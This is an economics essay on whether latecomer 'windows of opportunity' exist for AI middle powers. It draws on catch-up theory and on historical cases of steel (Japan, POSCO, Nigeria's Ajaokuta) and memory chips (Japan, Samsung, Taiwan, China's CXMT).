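# Latecomer windows of opportunity and the AI race among middle powers

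## Windows, latecomers and middle powers: the terms and the question

In the economics of industrial development, a window of opportunity is a period in which a change in technology, demand or policy makes it easier than usual for a latecomer to overtake the leaders of an industry. A latecomer is a country or firm that enters an industry that others already lead. Economists have used the idea to explain how Japan passed the United States in steel, and how South Korea later passed Japan. Governments outside the United States and China now apply much the same idea to artificial intelligence. On 18 November 2026 Eom Yeol, the head of AI policy at South Korea's science ministry, told a meeting in Seoul that this was the "last golden time" to catch up with the two leaders (안, 2026, *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*). A month earlier Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises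 the government, had warned that without urgent action the country risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

Claims like these amount to a closing-window narrative, in which a country must act by a near date or lose its chance for good. Such a claim can change policy whether or not it is true, because a minister who believes it has a reason to spend faster or put off safety rules. This raises two questions. The first is whether such windows existed in earlier industries, who got through them, and whether they closed. The second is how a deadline affects competition and safety when governments believe in it, which is also the subject of formal race models. Answering one question does not settle the other, since a real window in steel would not make officials in Seoul or London right about AI, and officials who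 are wrong about AI can still start a race.

### From backwardness to windows

The older part of the idea, that latecomers can have advantages, involves no deadline. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued against Marx's view that the advanced country shows the backward one its own future. He held that a backward country may develop differently "by the very virtue of its backwardness". It can borrow advanced technology that others have developed, and it can find substitutes for what it lacks. As Fishlow (2003) summarises the argument in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, England could industrialise through free markets, Germany used large banks to make up for scarce capital, and Russia, which was further behind, relied on the state. Later developers then grew in a faster spurt.

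In this scheme, the further behind a country falls by waiting, the more coercive the measures it needs in order to save and invest, but the opportunity does not expire. Growth economists still hold a version of this view. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) model firms behind the world frontier as able to adopt its techniques rapidly, unless weak schooling, poor management or barriers to adoption hinder them.

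The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete brought timing into the argument with *Catching up in technology* (1988), which introduced the phrase "windows of opportunity" to the study of catch-up. Perez later restated the argument for a United Nations conference in *Technological Change and Opportunities for Development as a Moving Target* (1999), which divides the life of a technology into four phases and describes what an entrant needs in each. At maturity the work is routine and a newcomer can use unskilled labour, but plants are expensive, markets stagnate and productivity has little room to improve. In the middle phases established firms hold the know-how, and their experience lets them absorb improvements faster than followers can. The opening phase is surprisingly favourable to newcomers, because investment costs are still fairly low and potential profits are high. If the product belongs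 to the start of a technological revolution, the necessary knowledge is usually available in universities and other public places. Experience counts for little at that point, and experience of the old way of working can even be a hindrance.

Perez rates the size of the window in each phase separately for firms that challenge the leaders on their own and for firms that join them as suppliers or partners.

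| Phase of the technology | What firms compete on | Window for an independent challenger | Window for a supplier or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Product quality | Wide | Narrow |
| Early growth | Process efficiency | Narrow | Very narrow |
| Late growth | Scale and market power | Very narrow | Widening |
| Maturity | Falling costs | Widening | Very wide |

A challenger's window of opportunity closes and then partly reopens, but the later opportunity is worth less. In the journal version of *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, Pérez (2001) calls catching up on mature technologies alone "extremely unlikely". The best time to catch up is when two technological revolutions overlap, and a country can use the old one's mature technologies as a training ground while entering the new one early.

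That overlap lasts some 20 years or more. A "golden time" of a few years is therefore a much narrower claim than Perez's, and it concerns only one phase of one technology. Her scheme does not give phases a fixed length, and the path from a radical innovation to maturity can take a few years or several decades. Early entry also does not guarantee lasting success. Many firms from developing countries entered microelectronics and software early and did well at first, but later disappeared.

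### Three windows and four stages

The fullest account of windows is *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (2017), by Keun Lee of Seoul National University and Franco Malerba of Bocconi University. They treat an industry as a system of firms, knowledge, customers and institutions, and argue that a sharp change in any of these can open a window. They distinguish three kinds of window.

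A technology window opens when a new technology devalues the old one. German firms led the camera industry with rangefinder models. The single-lens reflex camera was also developed in Germany, but Japanese firms improved and commercialised it, and by the mid-1960s Japan led the industry.

A demand window opens when a new kind of customer appears, when a market grows suddenly, or when a slump drives weak firms out and makes entry cheap. Regional jets are an example. Contracts between American airlines and their pilots' unions kept subcontracted pilots on regional routes from flying aircraft with more than 50 seats. Fokker and British Aerospace sold larger planes, while Bombardier of Canada built for the 50-seat market and took the lead in 1995. When the limits loosened in the 2000s and airlines wanted 70 to 120 seats again, the lead passed to Embraer of Brazil.

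An institutional or policy window opens when governments change the rules, for instance through research programmes, subsidies, technical standards or restrictions on foreign firms. In wine, European Union subsidies and controls tied French and Italian producers to their existing products while American and Australian growers expanded. If a government's own subsidy counts as a window, the government can open one whenever it likes. A claim that time is running out therefore needs to rest on some change that the government does not control.

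The outcome of a window of opportunity depends on how firms respond to it. Established firms often respond badly, and Lee and Malerba use the term "incumbent trap" for a leader that stays with the plant, skills and customers that a new technology is devaluing. Staying can be a reasonable choice, because new technologies often start out more expensive, less productive and less reliable than the old ones, so the firm that is best at the old technology has the least reason to switch. Some new technologies also suit the incumbents. When cameras went digital in the 1980s, most of the design still came from the single-lens reflex, Japanese firms already understood the electronics, and they kept their lead for more than two decades.

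Latecomers have to spot the opening and commit to it, and they need universities, finance and regulation that support the move. Leapfrogging means overtaking by adopting a new technology without first mastering the old one, and Lee and Malerba restrict it to latecomers that have already built up capabilities. They also conclude that windows open "often and unexpectedly", while preparation takes time. If that is right, an effort that begins when officials announce the window is probably late. *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers* (2022) similarly warns that nobody can plan catch-up in detail, because it depends on outside events and on actors who read them differently.

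The standard catch-up cycle has four stages:

1. **Entry.** A latecomer starts producing, usually with the help of low wages, a cheap currency or state support.
2. **Gradual catch-up.** It gains market share, often at the cheap end of the market, and learns by doing.
3. **Forging ahead.** A window opens, the latecomer responds better than the incumbent, and it takes the lead.
4. **Falling behind.** The new leader loses its position to the next latecomer.

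Many countries never reach the third stage. In an aborted catch-up, a latecomer's rise stalls during gradual catch-up and then turns into decline. Lee and Malerba's example is the Irish software industry, which began to close on the United States but never reached the lead. They attribute such failures to latecomers that cannot move up to more valuable products, and to weak support from the surrounding system when new technologies or markets arrive. A simulation they built with Landini suggests a different cause, which is that the window itself can be too small for the latecomer to gain momentum. The difference matters for policy, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether a country whose rise has stalled missed its chance or never had much of one.

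### What makes a country an AI middle power

The latecomers in AI are usually called middle powers, but the term is contested. Scholars of international relations variously classify states by material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how they describe themselves. Writers on AI have narrowed the term in different ways.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others deploy AI. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A jurisdiction hosts one if a developer headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model using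 more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the frontier threshold in a California law. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere, respectively, train general-purpose models there, but outside estimates of their computing power put both companies below the threshold. Wealth is not a criterion, so the group includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

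Chatham House, a policy institute in London, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in the AI race but still aim to influence how AI develops and how governments regulate it. This definition works well enough for the institute's purpose, which is to find realistic forms of sovereign AI, meaning a state's effort to develop, run or control AI according to its own interests. But it is a problem for studying catch-up, because it rules out any window to the frontier for middle powers, whatever the evidence about steel or phones.

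The test that Schwab and colleagues apply leaves the matter open, because a country can leave the group by training a large enough model. But the threshold is a fixed amount of computing, while the best models keep improving, so a country could cross it and still be falling further behind the leaders. Hosting a frontier developer in this sense is therefore different from catch-up, which means closing the gap in world market share or capability.

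### Four tests for a window

Almost any period of change can look like a window to someone, so the historical cases need common tests. These tests consist mainly of four questions.

1. **Was there a datable change?** A new process, a new regulation or a price collapse has a date. "Technology is moving fast" does not, and it would make every year the last chance.
2. **Did the change devalue what incumbents owned or knew?** The single-lens reflex did this to German camera makers. The digital version was just as datable, but it left Japanese firms' knowledge intact, and they stayed in front.
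3. **Did latecomers who moved then do better than comparable ones who did not?** The comparison has to be between countries with similar capabilities beforehand. A strong country that beats a weak one shows nothing about timing.
4. **Did entry become harder afterwards?** Costs may have risen, or know-how may have settled inside a few firms.

A datable change that devalued the incumbents' assets shows that a window opened. Better results for the latecomers who moved show that it mattered, and harder entry afterwards shows that it closed. Officials' deadlines depend on when the window closes, which is easy to misjudge. One leader staying ahead for a long time is weak evidence of closure, because the leader may simply be good. A mechanism for closure is better evidence, and research on individual firms offers one. In *Perfect timing?* (2013), a study of when firms enter new markets, the window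 opens once a dominant category (a shared idea of what the product is) emerges and closes once a dominant design does, so a firm can enter too early as well as too late.

Even proof that a window has closed does not show that latecomers are shut out for good. In cameras, Sony, Panasonic and Samsung gained ground with mirrorless models around 2010, more than four decades after Japan had overtaken Germany. Anyone who claims that a window is the last one has to explain why no later change will open another.

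### The hindsight problem

People mostly identify windows of opportunity after someone has used them. Suppose ten governments back a domestic industry when a new process appears, and one of those industries ends up leading the world. The case studies will be about that one, and their readers will conclude that moving early works, even though nine of the ten attempts failed.

The literature on catch-up is open to this worry. Lee and Malerba cover six industries and fourteen episodes: eleven changes of leader, two cases in which the leader held on, and one in which the old leader came back. Every industry had at least one change of leader, so the sample includes none in which every latecomer failed. This makes it useful for studying how leadership changes but poor for estimating a latecomer's odds. Fishlow makes a related complaint about Gerschenkron, who treated Austria as a failed case but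 did not make failure central to his theory. Perez addresses the missing cases more directly, noting that many more countries had little success with imported technology than the few in Asia that did well, though their attempts looked similar.

Hindsight also makes the challengers' judgement look better than it was. Lee and Malerba concede that an incumbent trap may only become visible afterwards. Some of the new technologies that leaders ignored presumably turned out to be worse, and nobody writes about those as windows. A government deciding about AI today has to judge without knowing how the technology will turn out.

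One partial remedy is to start from the change itself and count everyone who tried to use it, including expensive disappointments such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s. Another is simulation. Li, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *From lagging behind to going beyond*, modelled the Chinese mobile phone industry and ran counterfactual versions of its history, which at least allows a comparison with what actually happened. But researchers design such models to fit a history whose outcome they already know. Better evidence comes from comparable countries that faced the same change and chose differently.

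## Steel: Japan and Korea overtake with the oxygen furnace

Steel allows this kind of comparison because the oxygen furnace became available to every large producer in the 1950s, and they adopted it at very different speeds.

### The furnace, the caster and the reason to wait

An integrated steelworks first smelts iron ore with coke in a blast furnace. The liquid iron contains too much carbon, so a second furnace burns off the excess. Until the 1950s most producers did this in an open-hearth furnace, where a flame heated a shallow bath of iron and scrap. The basic oxygen furnace, which Austrian engineers developed after the Second World War, blows pure oxygen into the molten iron. This burns the carbon and gives off enough heat to keep the metal liquid without other fuel. *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2005) puts the time for one batch at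 about 45 minutes, compared with six hours in an open hearth.

Continuous casting changed the next step. Previously, workers poured liquid steel into moulds, let it set into ingots, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into slabs. A continuous caster shapes the steel into slabs as it solidifies, so the works needs no ingots and no mill to roll them. Casters spread later than the oxygen furnace, and in the 1970s they still could not handle some common grades of steel.

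A company building from nothing had little reason to choose an open hearth once the oxygen furnace had proved itself. A company that already owned one could not recover the money it had spent, so replacement paid only if the full cost of the new furnace, including construction, was lower than the running cost of the old one. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, quotes an estimate that the oxygen furnace saved at most $1.10 a ton in running costs and cost $18 per ton of annual capacity to build. The savings would take more than sixteen years to repay the construction cost, before interest. When scrap was cheap, the oxygen furnace could cost over $7 a ton more to run than the open hearth, because it can melt only a limited amount of scrap. Tarr, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, concluded that nobody should have built an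 open hearth after 1956, but that scrapping a new one did not pay.

Lee and Malerba treat the American decline as an incumbent trap. According to a history from ASM International, a society of materials engineers, 21 oxygen furnaces were already operating when U.S. Steel built its first two in 1963, which seems to support their view.

Tarr disagrees. He divided each country's growth in oxygen-furnace output by its growth in total steel output to measure whether firms chose the right furnace when they expanded. The United States ranked first among 28 countries in both 1956–64 and 1964–74. On the same measure for continuous casting, it scored 109% in 1969–74, against 76% for Japan. The measure favors slow-growing countries, because replacing an old furnace raises oxygen-furnace output without raising total output. But Tarr's main point seems right that other countries had more modern plants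 largely because they were building more of them. An American manager who kept a 1955 furnace running may have made a sound decision every year and still ended up with an old steelworks.

### Japan buys an Austrian furnace

Japanese firms' steel output more than quadrupled between 1953 and 1964. Nakamura and Ohashi found that the oxygen furnace's share of Japanese output rose from 4.1% in 1957 to 83.4% in 1968. By 1965 the share had passed 55%, higher than in any other country, according to Resources' *Steel is where you make it in Japan*.

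Japanese steelmakers licensed the technology cheaply from abroad. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry formed them into a single buyer and negotiated a fixed fee of $1.4 million for the whole group. That came to less than half a cent a ton on the roughly 320 million tons they made under the licence, while North American firms faced royalties of 15 to 25 cents a ton or more. Direct subsidies seem to have mattered less. Tarr and his colleagues spent about a year and a half of working time looking for steel subsidies in ten countries, and judged Japan's negligible.

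Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that a plant lost more than 14% of its productivity when it adopted the oxygen furnace, because what its crews had learned on open hearths did not carry over. They also estimate that without the oxygen furnace, output would have grown by 2.3% a year from 1957 to 1968, instead of the actual 15.2%. The gap probably overstates the furnace's contribution, since firms facing such strong demand would presumably have built more open hearths.

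Lee and Ki (2017), in *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry*, write that Japan took the lead from the United States in 1980. The oxygen furnace had been in commercial use since 1952, and Japan had largely finished converting to it by 1968. Even a latecomer that moved early took a long time to turn the gains into leadership.

### POSCO buys in a slump

South Korea started later than Japan, with a small home market, little capital and no experience of integrated steelmaking. The government founded Pohang Iron and Steel, now POSCO, in 1968. A World Bank report that year called the plan premature, and attempts to borrow from the United States and Germany failed. *Case Study of POSCO* (Lee and Lee, 2009) recounts that President Park Chung-hee then diverted about $100 million of Japan's compensation for colonial rule to the project. *Pohang Iron and Steel Company Ltd*,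 a company history, puts Japanese finance for the first works at about $128 million, most of it from state lenders. The state made up for the lack of private capital, much as Gerschenkron's account of late industrialisers would predict.

A group of Japanese steelmakers also supplied the know-how, designing POSCO's first works and training Koreans to run it. Wilson Center's *Park Tae Joon* notes that Nippon Steel, which POSCO would later overtake, gave technical help. POSCO had nobody able to judge the design, so it asked the Australian producer BHP to check it. Between 1968 and 1979, more than 1,500 employees went abroad for training. Korean labour per ton of steel fell from 32.65 hours in 1975 to 9.62 in 1984, while Japan's fell from 10.8 to 6.5.

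POSCO did not start with the newest technology when it entered the steel industry. It opened in 1973 with oxygen furnaces, a technology then about twenty years old, and cast its steel as ingots. Continuous casting was available, but Lee and Malerba point out that POSCO was only starting to make steel and did not adopt it. The Korea Times (2010) lists casters among the equipment the company added later.

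POSCO did take advantage of a downturn. The oil shocks of the 1970s cut demand for steelmaking equipment, its makers lowered their bids, and established steel producers became more willing to sell advanced technology. POSCO used the slump after the second shock to equip its second works, at Gwangyang. Lee and Lee put its construction cost at about $400 per ton, against $590 in Japan, $820 in the United States and $1,750 in Brazil. Cheap equipment explains only part of this gap. The state also provided sites, ports and railways at low cost, and POSCO finished 23 of the 26 facilities at Pohang ahead of schedule.

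POSCO's output passed Nippon Steel's in 1998, though Japan as a country still made more steel than South Korea in 2016. Lee and Ki call POSCO's route "stage-skipping", in contrast to Japan's early commitment to a new technology.

### Steelworks that did not catch up

Nigeria chose the same technology soon afterwards. In 1979 it hired a Soviet state contractor to build a works at Ajaokuta, with a blast furnace, two oxygen furnaces and an initial capacity of 1.3 million tons a year, slightly more than POSCO's first phase. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), an opinion column from the Abuja newspaper *Daily Trust*, puts the project's cost at $8 billion to $10 billion, with no steel produced commercially. A leaked 2003 US embassy report, quoted by BusinessDay, gave lower estimates of at least $5 billion from the Nigerian government and about $7 billion from the World Bank. Even at $5 billion, the project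 cost nearly ten times as much per ton of capacity as POSCO, though the figures are not adjusted for inflation and some of Nigeria's money went into a second phase.

Nigeria ran out of money in 1983 and stopped paying the contractor. Officials then ordered Western equipment for the second phase, but it did not fit the Soviet-designed furnace, and the collapse of the Soviet Union ended the contractor's funding. In 1994 the government declared the plant 98% complete, measured by the weight of installed equipment. The plant had no supply of coking coal, and its railway link to the iron mine was not ready until 2020. The embassy report blamed inflated contracts and kickbacks to senior officials. *FG nears $2bn Ajaokuta Steel revival deal with Chinese investor* (Usim, 2026) reported that the government hoped to sign a rescue agreement before the end of 2026.

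The world slump that let POSCO buy equipment cheaply also hurt Nigeria, which was building Ajaokuta and whose budget depended on oil. A downturn is a window of opportunity only for a buyer that still has money or credit.

*The evolution of non-OECD countries in the twenty-first century* (Sekiguchi, 2021) compares the steel trade of 51 countries outside the mostly rich OECD in 2001–03 and 2016–18. Only a few had become more competitive. China and Iran became net exporters, while Argentina and Venezuela became net importers. Outside the OECD, a 10% increase in steel output was associated with a 4.8% increase in exports, but the link held only for simple products such as bars, not for sheet. Many latecomers had learned to make steel, but not the kinds that earn the most.

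### Did the window close?

Steel passes the first of the four tests for a window because the change can be dated to 1952, when the oxygen furnace entered commercial use. The furnace also made incumbents' open-hearth skills less valuable, as the productivity loss in Japanese plants shows, while POSCO had no such skills to lose. Incumbents' existing equipment lost less value than their skills did, since a recent open hearth was still worth running.

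It is harder to say whether countries that moved early did better than similar ones that waited. The Soviet Union made steel by a modified oxygen process in 1956, yet its plan for 1959–65 put 79% of new capacity into open hearths, which Tarr judged exactly the wrong choice. Russia and Ukraine were still running some open hearths in this century, yet both remained net exporters throughout Sekiguchi's period. Abundant ore and coal may mask the effects of a technical mistake for decades. Nigeria is a poor match for South Korea because the two differed in so much besides timing. The evidence that early adoption helped therefore rests mainly on Japan, which was also growing faster than its rivals.

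It is clearer that the window stayed open for decades. POSCO entered with the oxygen furnace 21 years after its first commercial use, and China's rise came much later. China became the largest steel producer in 1996, when it still imported more steel than it exported. From about 2005, when the process was half a century old, Chinese firms built large new works on the coast, again with blast furnaces and oxygen furnaces. Sekiguchi calculates that world steel output rose from 852 million tons in 2001 to 1,826 million in 2018, and that China accounted for 92.4% of the growth in steel made with blast furnaces and oxygen furnaces.

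Arguably, the original window did close and China's own demand opened another. Few countries have a home market that large, so China's success does not show that a small latecomer could have done the same. Building a blast furnace works also became more expensive. A modern one must make about 3 million tons a year to be efficient and costs about $4 billion, while POSCO's first phase made about a third as much steel. Electric furnaces opened a cheaper route. A mill that melts scrap in one can be efficient at 0.3 million tons a year and a cost of $100 million, and Iran became a net exporter mainly with electric furnaces.

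On either reading, latecomers still had chances to enter the steel industry after the 1970s. A Korean official who warned in 1970 that newcomers would soon be shut out permanently would have been wrong, but the Pohang works would still have been worth building.

Latecomers had this much time largely because the product changed slowly. Crude steel from an old furnace is much the same as crude steel from a new one, so a steelworks behind the frontier could earn money while its staff learned. Even in Japan's unusually fast conversion, the new furnace took 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of output. The average across 265 innovations in one study was 41 years. POSCO could cast ingots for years and install continuous casters when it was able to run them. It overtook Nippon Steel 25 years after making its first steel. Much of the knowledge was also built into equipment that suppliers wanted to sell,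 so a country that missed one round of investment could take part in the next. Makers of memory chips don't have this much time, because their products are obsolete within a few years.

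## Memory chips: two changes of leader, then none

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's working memory. For decades, a new generation of DRAM chips came out every three or four years, usually with four times the capacity of the last. Makers name each generation by the number of bits a chip stores, so a 1K chip holds about a thousand bits and a 4K chip about four thousand. Prices are high while a generation is new and then fall quickly, so a firm that enters late sells at lower prices.

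*Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) compares memory chips with steel, where the leaders had reason to keep their old furnaces. All chipmakers have to re-equip for every generation of chips, so old plants hold the leaders back much less. Leadership in memory still changed twice, from the United States to Japan in the early 1980s and from Japan to South Korea in the 1990s. It has stayed in South Korea since.

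### Japan aims at two generations

Japanese electronics companies such as NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba had worked since the 1960s to close the gap with American chipmakers. By 1976 they dominated their home market in all but the most advanced integrated circuits. But American firms brought out the 4K chip as the Japanese companies were closing in on the 1K, and the 16K when the Japanese companies had nearly mastered the 4K. A follower that starts on a chip its rivals already sell can develop it faster than they did and still finish just as the next generation arrives.

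In the late 1970s the Japanese firms began developing two generations at once, the 16K chip that American firms already had and the 64K chip that nobody had yet. They had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans. Shin calls this a "dynamic catch-up strategy". Unlike leapfrogging, it skipped no generation. Japan took the lead mainly by making 16K chips better and more cheaply, then extended that lead with the 64K.

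In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory chips for its own products, compared the quality of 16K chips from three American and three Japanese makers. Chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as chips from the worst Japanese firm. This was one customer's test of one product, but the market also shifted toward Japanese makers, and most American producers, including Intel, gave up DRAM.

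Working on two generations at once is expensive. Between 1973 and 1978 Japanese chipmakers put 17.8% of their sales into capital spending, compared with 12% for American ones, which, unlike the Japanese, had cut back after the 1973 oil shock. Japan's total spending did not pass America's until 1983, after Japan had taken the lead in memory. Japanese firms apparently won with less money because they concentrated it on memory.

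Company structure explains much of the difference in spending. American antitrust rules stopped AT&T and IBM from selling chips on the open market, which left that market to specialists that depended on chip sales and cut investment in every slump. The Japanese makers were divisions of diversified groups, which could pay for new chip plants out of earnings from other products. They also had easy credit and the protection of a tariff on imported chips, which was 15% for many years and still about 10% in 1980.

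Accounts differ on how much the VLSI (very-large-scale integration) Project of 1976–80, the Japanese government's best-known contribution, mattered. It was a joint programme of government and industry to develop chips for the next generation of computers, and it produced more than 1,000 patents, most of them for small improvements. American congressional reports and trade journals of the early 1980s gave it much of the credit for Japan's success. Later researchers found that the companies cooperated mainly on electron-beam equipment, and that only 15–20% of the budget went to joint laboratories. Shin, who takes a middle position, thinks the project mattered because it turned the companies towards next-generation chips and better production methods.

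That is plausible but hard to test, since IBM's own plans for such chips were already pushing Japanese firms in the same direction. Those firms had also kept investing through the oil shock, three years before the project began, so the project alone cannot explain their higher spending.

### Samsung enters against official advice

South Korea entered the chip industry in the mid-1960s by assembling chips for American companies, which supplied all the equipment and materials and exported all the products. In the early 1980s the largest chaebols, the family-controlled business groups that dominate the Korean economy, decided to copy Japan's success in memory chips. Samsung went first, and Hyundai and LG followed.

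The government was sceptical. The Korea Development Institute, a state research body, argued in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, income per head above $10,000 and a home market that bought more than half of the output. In East Asia, only Japan met these conditions. One senior official said privately that the venture would be the first business failure of Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul. Both stories come from Samsung insiders. The state later added support programmes, but the companies took the initiative in chips, whereas the government had founded the steelmaker POSCO.

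Korea produced its first commercial DRAM, a 64K chip, in 1984. Samsung's memory business lost money for its first seven years and might have closed without help from the rest of the group. Korean producers invested more than half of their sales revenue through the 1980s. They also depended on foreign suppliers and customers. In 1989 Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of its raw materials, and exported about 90% of the chips it made. Japan had cut the imported share of its equipment from 70–80% to about half between 1976 and 1980, because its existing machinery industry could make some of it. Korea's dependence on imports did not keep it from taking the lead, since foreign suppliers were willing to sell.

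A trade dispute between the United States and Japan also helped Korean chipmakers. In the mid-1980s, as Korean 64K chips reached the market, Japanese producers were allegedly selling below cost to drive the newcomers out. The 1986 Semiconductor Trade Agreement between the two countries effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. Prices of 256K chips stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese firms made an estimated $3–4 billion in extra profit, and Korean and Taiwanese firms had time to recover some of their spending. Lee and Malerba count the agreement as an institutional window for Korea, though its purpose was to limit price competition between Japanese and American firms.

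Samsung then did what the Japanese had done, developing the 4M and 16M chips (4 and 16 million bits) almost simultaneously. It also made two risky technical choices. The first was to move all its production to 8-inch wafers, the silicon discs on which many chips are made at once, when only IBM had done so. The second was to stack memory cells upwards, because they no longer fitted on a chip's flat surface. Hitachi also stacked them, as Hyundai and LG later did, while Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, put them in trenches.

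The leading firms were evenly divided between stacking and trenches, so the right choice was not obvious at the time. Samsung chose stacking because it expected trenches to make chips harder to shrink. Toshiba and NEC ran into falling yields (the share of chips that work) and had to change methods midway. Hitachi led briefly with the 4M chip before Samsung passed it. Samsung took two years to bring the 16M chip from development to mass production, compared with three for its rivals, and in 1991 was the first to mass-produce it. It became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest maker of all memory chips in 1993. South Korea as a whole passed Japan in 1999, briefly lost the lead, and regained it in 2002.

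In the late 1980s, chipmakers widely believed that DRAM was becoming a commodity with thin margins, and the Japanese leaders turned their attention to custom chips and began investing heavily in them. Korean firms could not follow because they had no other chip business to move into.

### Why nobody followed Korea

The simplest reason for Korea's long lead is that Samsung kept investing after it took the lead. From 1987 to 1992 it put about 40% of its chip revenue into capital spending, twice the industry average. As the leader, it spent a smaller share of much larger sales. Its investment in DRAM averaged $1.13 billion a year from 1993 to 2000, 4.7 times the average of the four main Japanese producers. It also raised spending in 1998, when its competitors were cutting theirs.

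Larger wafers yield more chips but need more expensive equipment. Samsung twice bought this equipment early and during a recession, when suppliers gave large discounts, so each plant cost less. The table compares each wafer size with the one before it, using Samsung's figures as Shin reports them. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Change in wafer size | Plant cost per wafer at market prices | Plant cost per wafer for Samsung | Output per wafer | Samsung's plant cost per unit of output |
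|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 inches | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 33% lower |
| 8 to 12 inches | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 43% lower |

Samsung moved to 8-inch wafers as the challenger. By the time it moved to 12-inch wafers it was the leader, and it avoided the incumbent trap by running a pilot plant two to four years ahead of its competitors.

Samsung also became unusually quick at ramp-up, the step from a working design to full production. It had design and production on one site, and engineers from every stage worked on a new chip from the start. Pilot lines gave it a rough idea of yields before mass production began. It also learned to make current chips with the finer circuits it was developing for later ones. Its 16M chip shrank from 126.7 square millimetres in the first version, in 1991, to 60 in the third, at the end of 1995. A wafer could therefore hold about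 twice as many chips, and a rival just starting to make 16M chips had to compete with that higher output per wafer.

Two technical changes helped whoever was already ahead. Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, became a large market as mobile devices spread. Firms could make it on old DRAM production lines, so companies that had such lines could use them for longer. DRAM also became more complicated. About ten technical standards applied to it in the early 1990s, while one later type, DDR2, had about 330. The leader had more say in setting these standards and knew earlier what they would require. Shin thinks the cycle of leadership changes might have continued if latecomers had needed to compete only in DRAM.

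Much of this account comes from Samsung's own data and from interviews with its staff, who naturally stress the company's strengths. Japan's withdrawal was probably just as important. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses in 2000, the merged company later took over Mitsubishi's, and the American firm Micron eventually bought it.

Samsung's know-how could be copied. A senior Samsung engineer left in 2001 for Hynix, the company formed from Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses, and introduced Samsung's production methods there. Hynix, which had been in financial crisis, was the second-largest DRAM maker from 2004. But it already had factories and trained staff, which a newcomer would have lacked.

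### Processors and contract manufacturing

Leadership did not change in processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Intel created the microprocessor in 1971 and still led when Shin wrote in 2015, and the second-largest maker, AMD, was also American. Shin attributes this to processors' greater dependence on design. Memory needs the most capital relative to design work, and for a long time buyers could replace one firm's DRAM with another's as long as it met a few specifications. A latecomer with money and good factories could therefore compete on cost and quality without inventing a better product.

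Taiwan entered design-intensive chips through manufacturing rather than design. Companies such as TSMC and UMC make chips for firms like Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design and sell them but own no factories. Shin says the designers and manufacturers now share leadership in custom chips, and he does not count this as a change of leader. Taiwan's approach resembles the route Perez describes for suppliers and partners, and Taiwanese manufacturers have become indispensable to the American leaders.

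Taiwan's memory makers did less well than Korea's. They gave foreign leaders cheap production capacity in return for licensed technology. This saved them the time of developing their own but, according to DIGITIMES, could limit their profits and did not suit long-term competition. Korea and Taiwan entered the DRAM market at a similar time with different strategies, and both had new producers when the 1986 agreement supported prices, so they are the closest the industry has to a controlled comparison. Korea's firms went on to lead. Nanya, a Taiwanese maker, had 2% of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026.

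### High-bandwidth memory and the Chinese challengers

Demand from AI has recently moved the lead in memory chips between two South Korean companies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks DRAM chips to pass data quickly to an AI processor. SK Hynix, as Hynix is now called, supplied 70% of HBM in early 2025 and passed Samsung in DRAM revenue for the first time, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025). Samsung had led the memory market every year since 1992, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix beats Samsung to become global No.1 DRAM maker*. Samsung has since regained first place.

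The new challenger is CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts its share of world DRAM revenue at 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 10% a year later. The share fell to 9% in the third quarter of 2026, when Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%, as 박 (2026) reports in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

CXMT has grown during a boom. World DRAM revenue in that quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, almost entirely because of higher prices. The leaders are moving to more advanced products, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) describes smaller suppliers filling the gaps this leaves. CXMT's gross margin reached 89.5%, while Samsung lost money for years after it entered the industry.

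But a boom also enriches the incumbents. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will together have about $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Samsung gained on its rivals partly by spending when they could not or would not, and CXMT cannot count on its own rivals to hold back.

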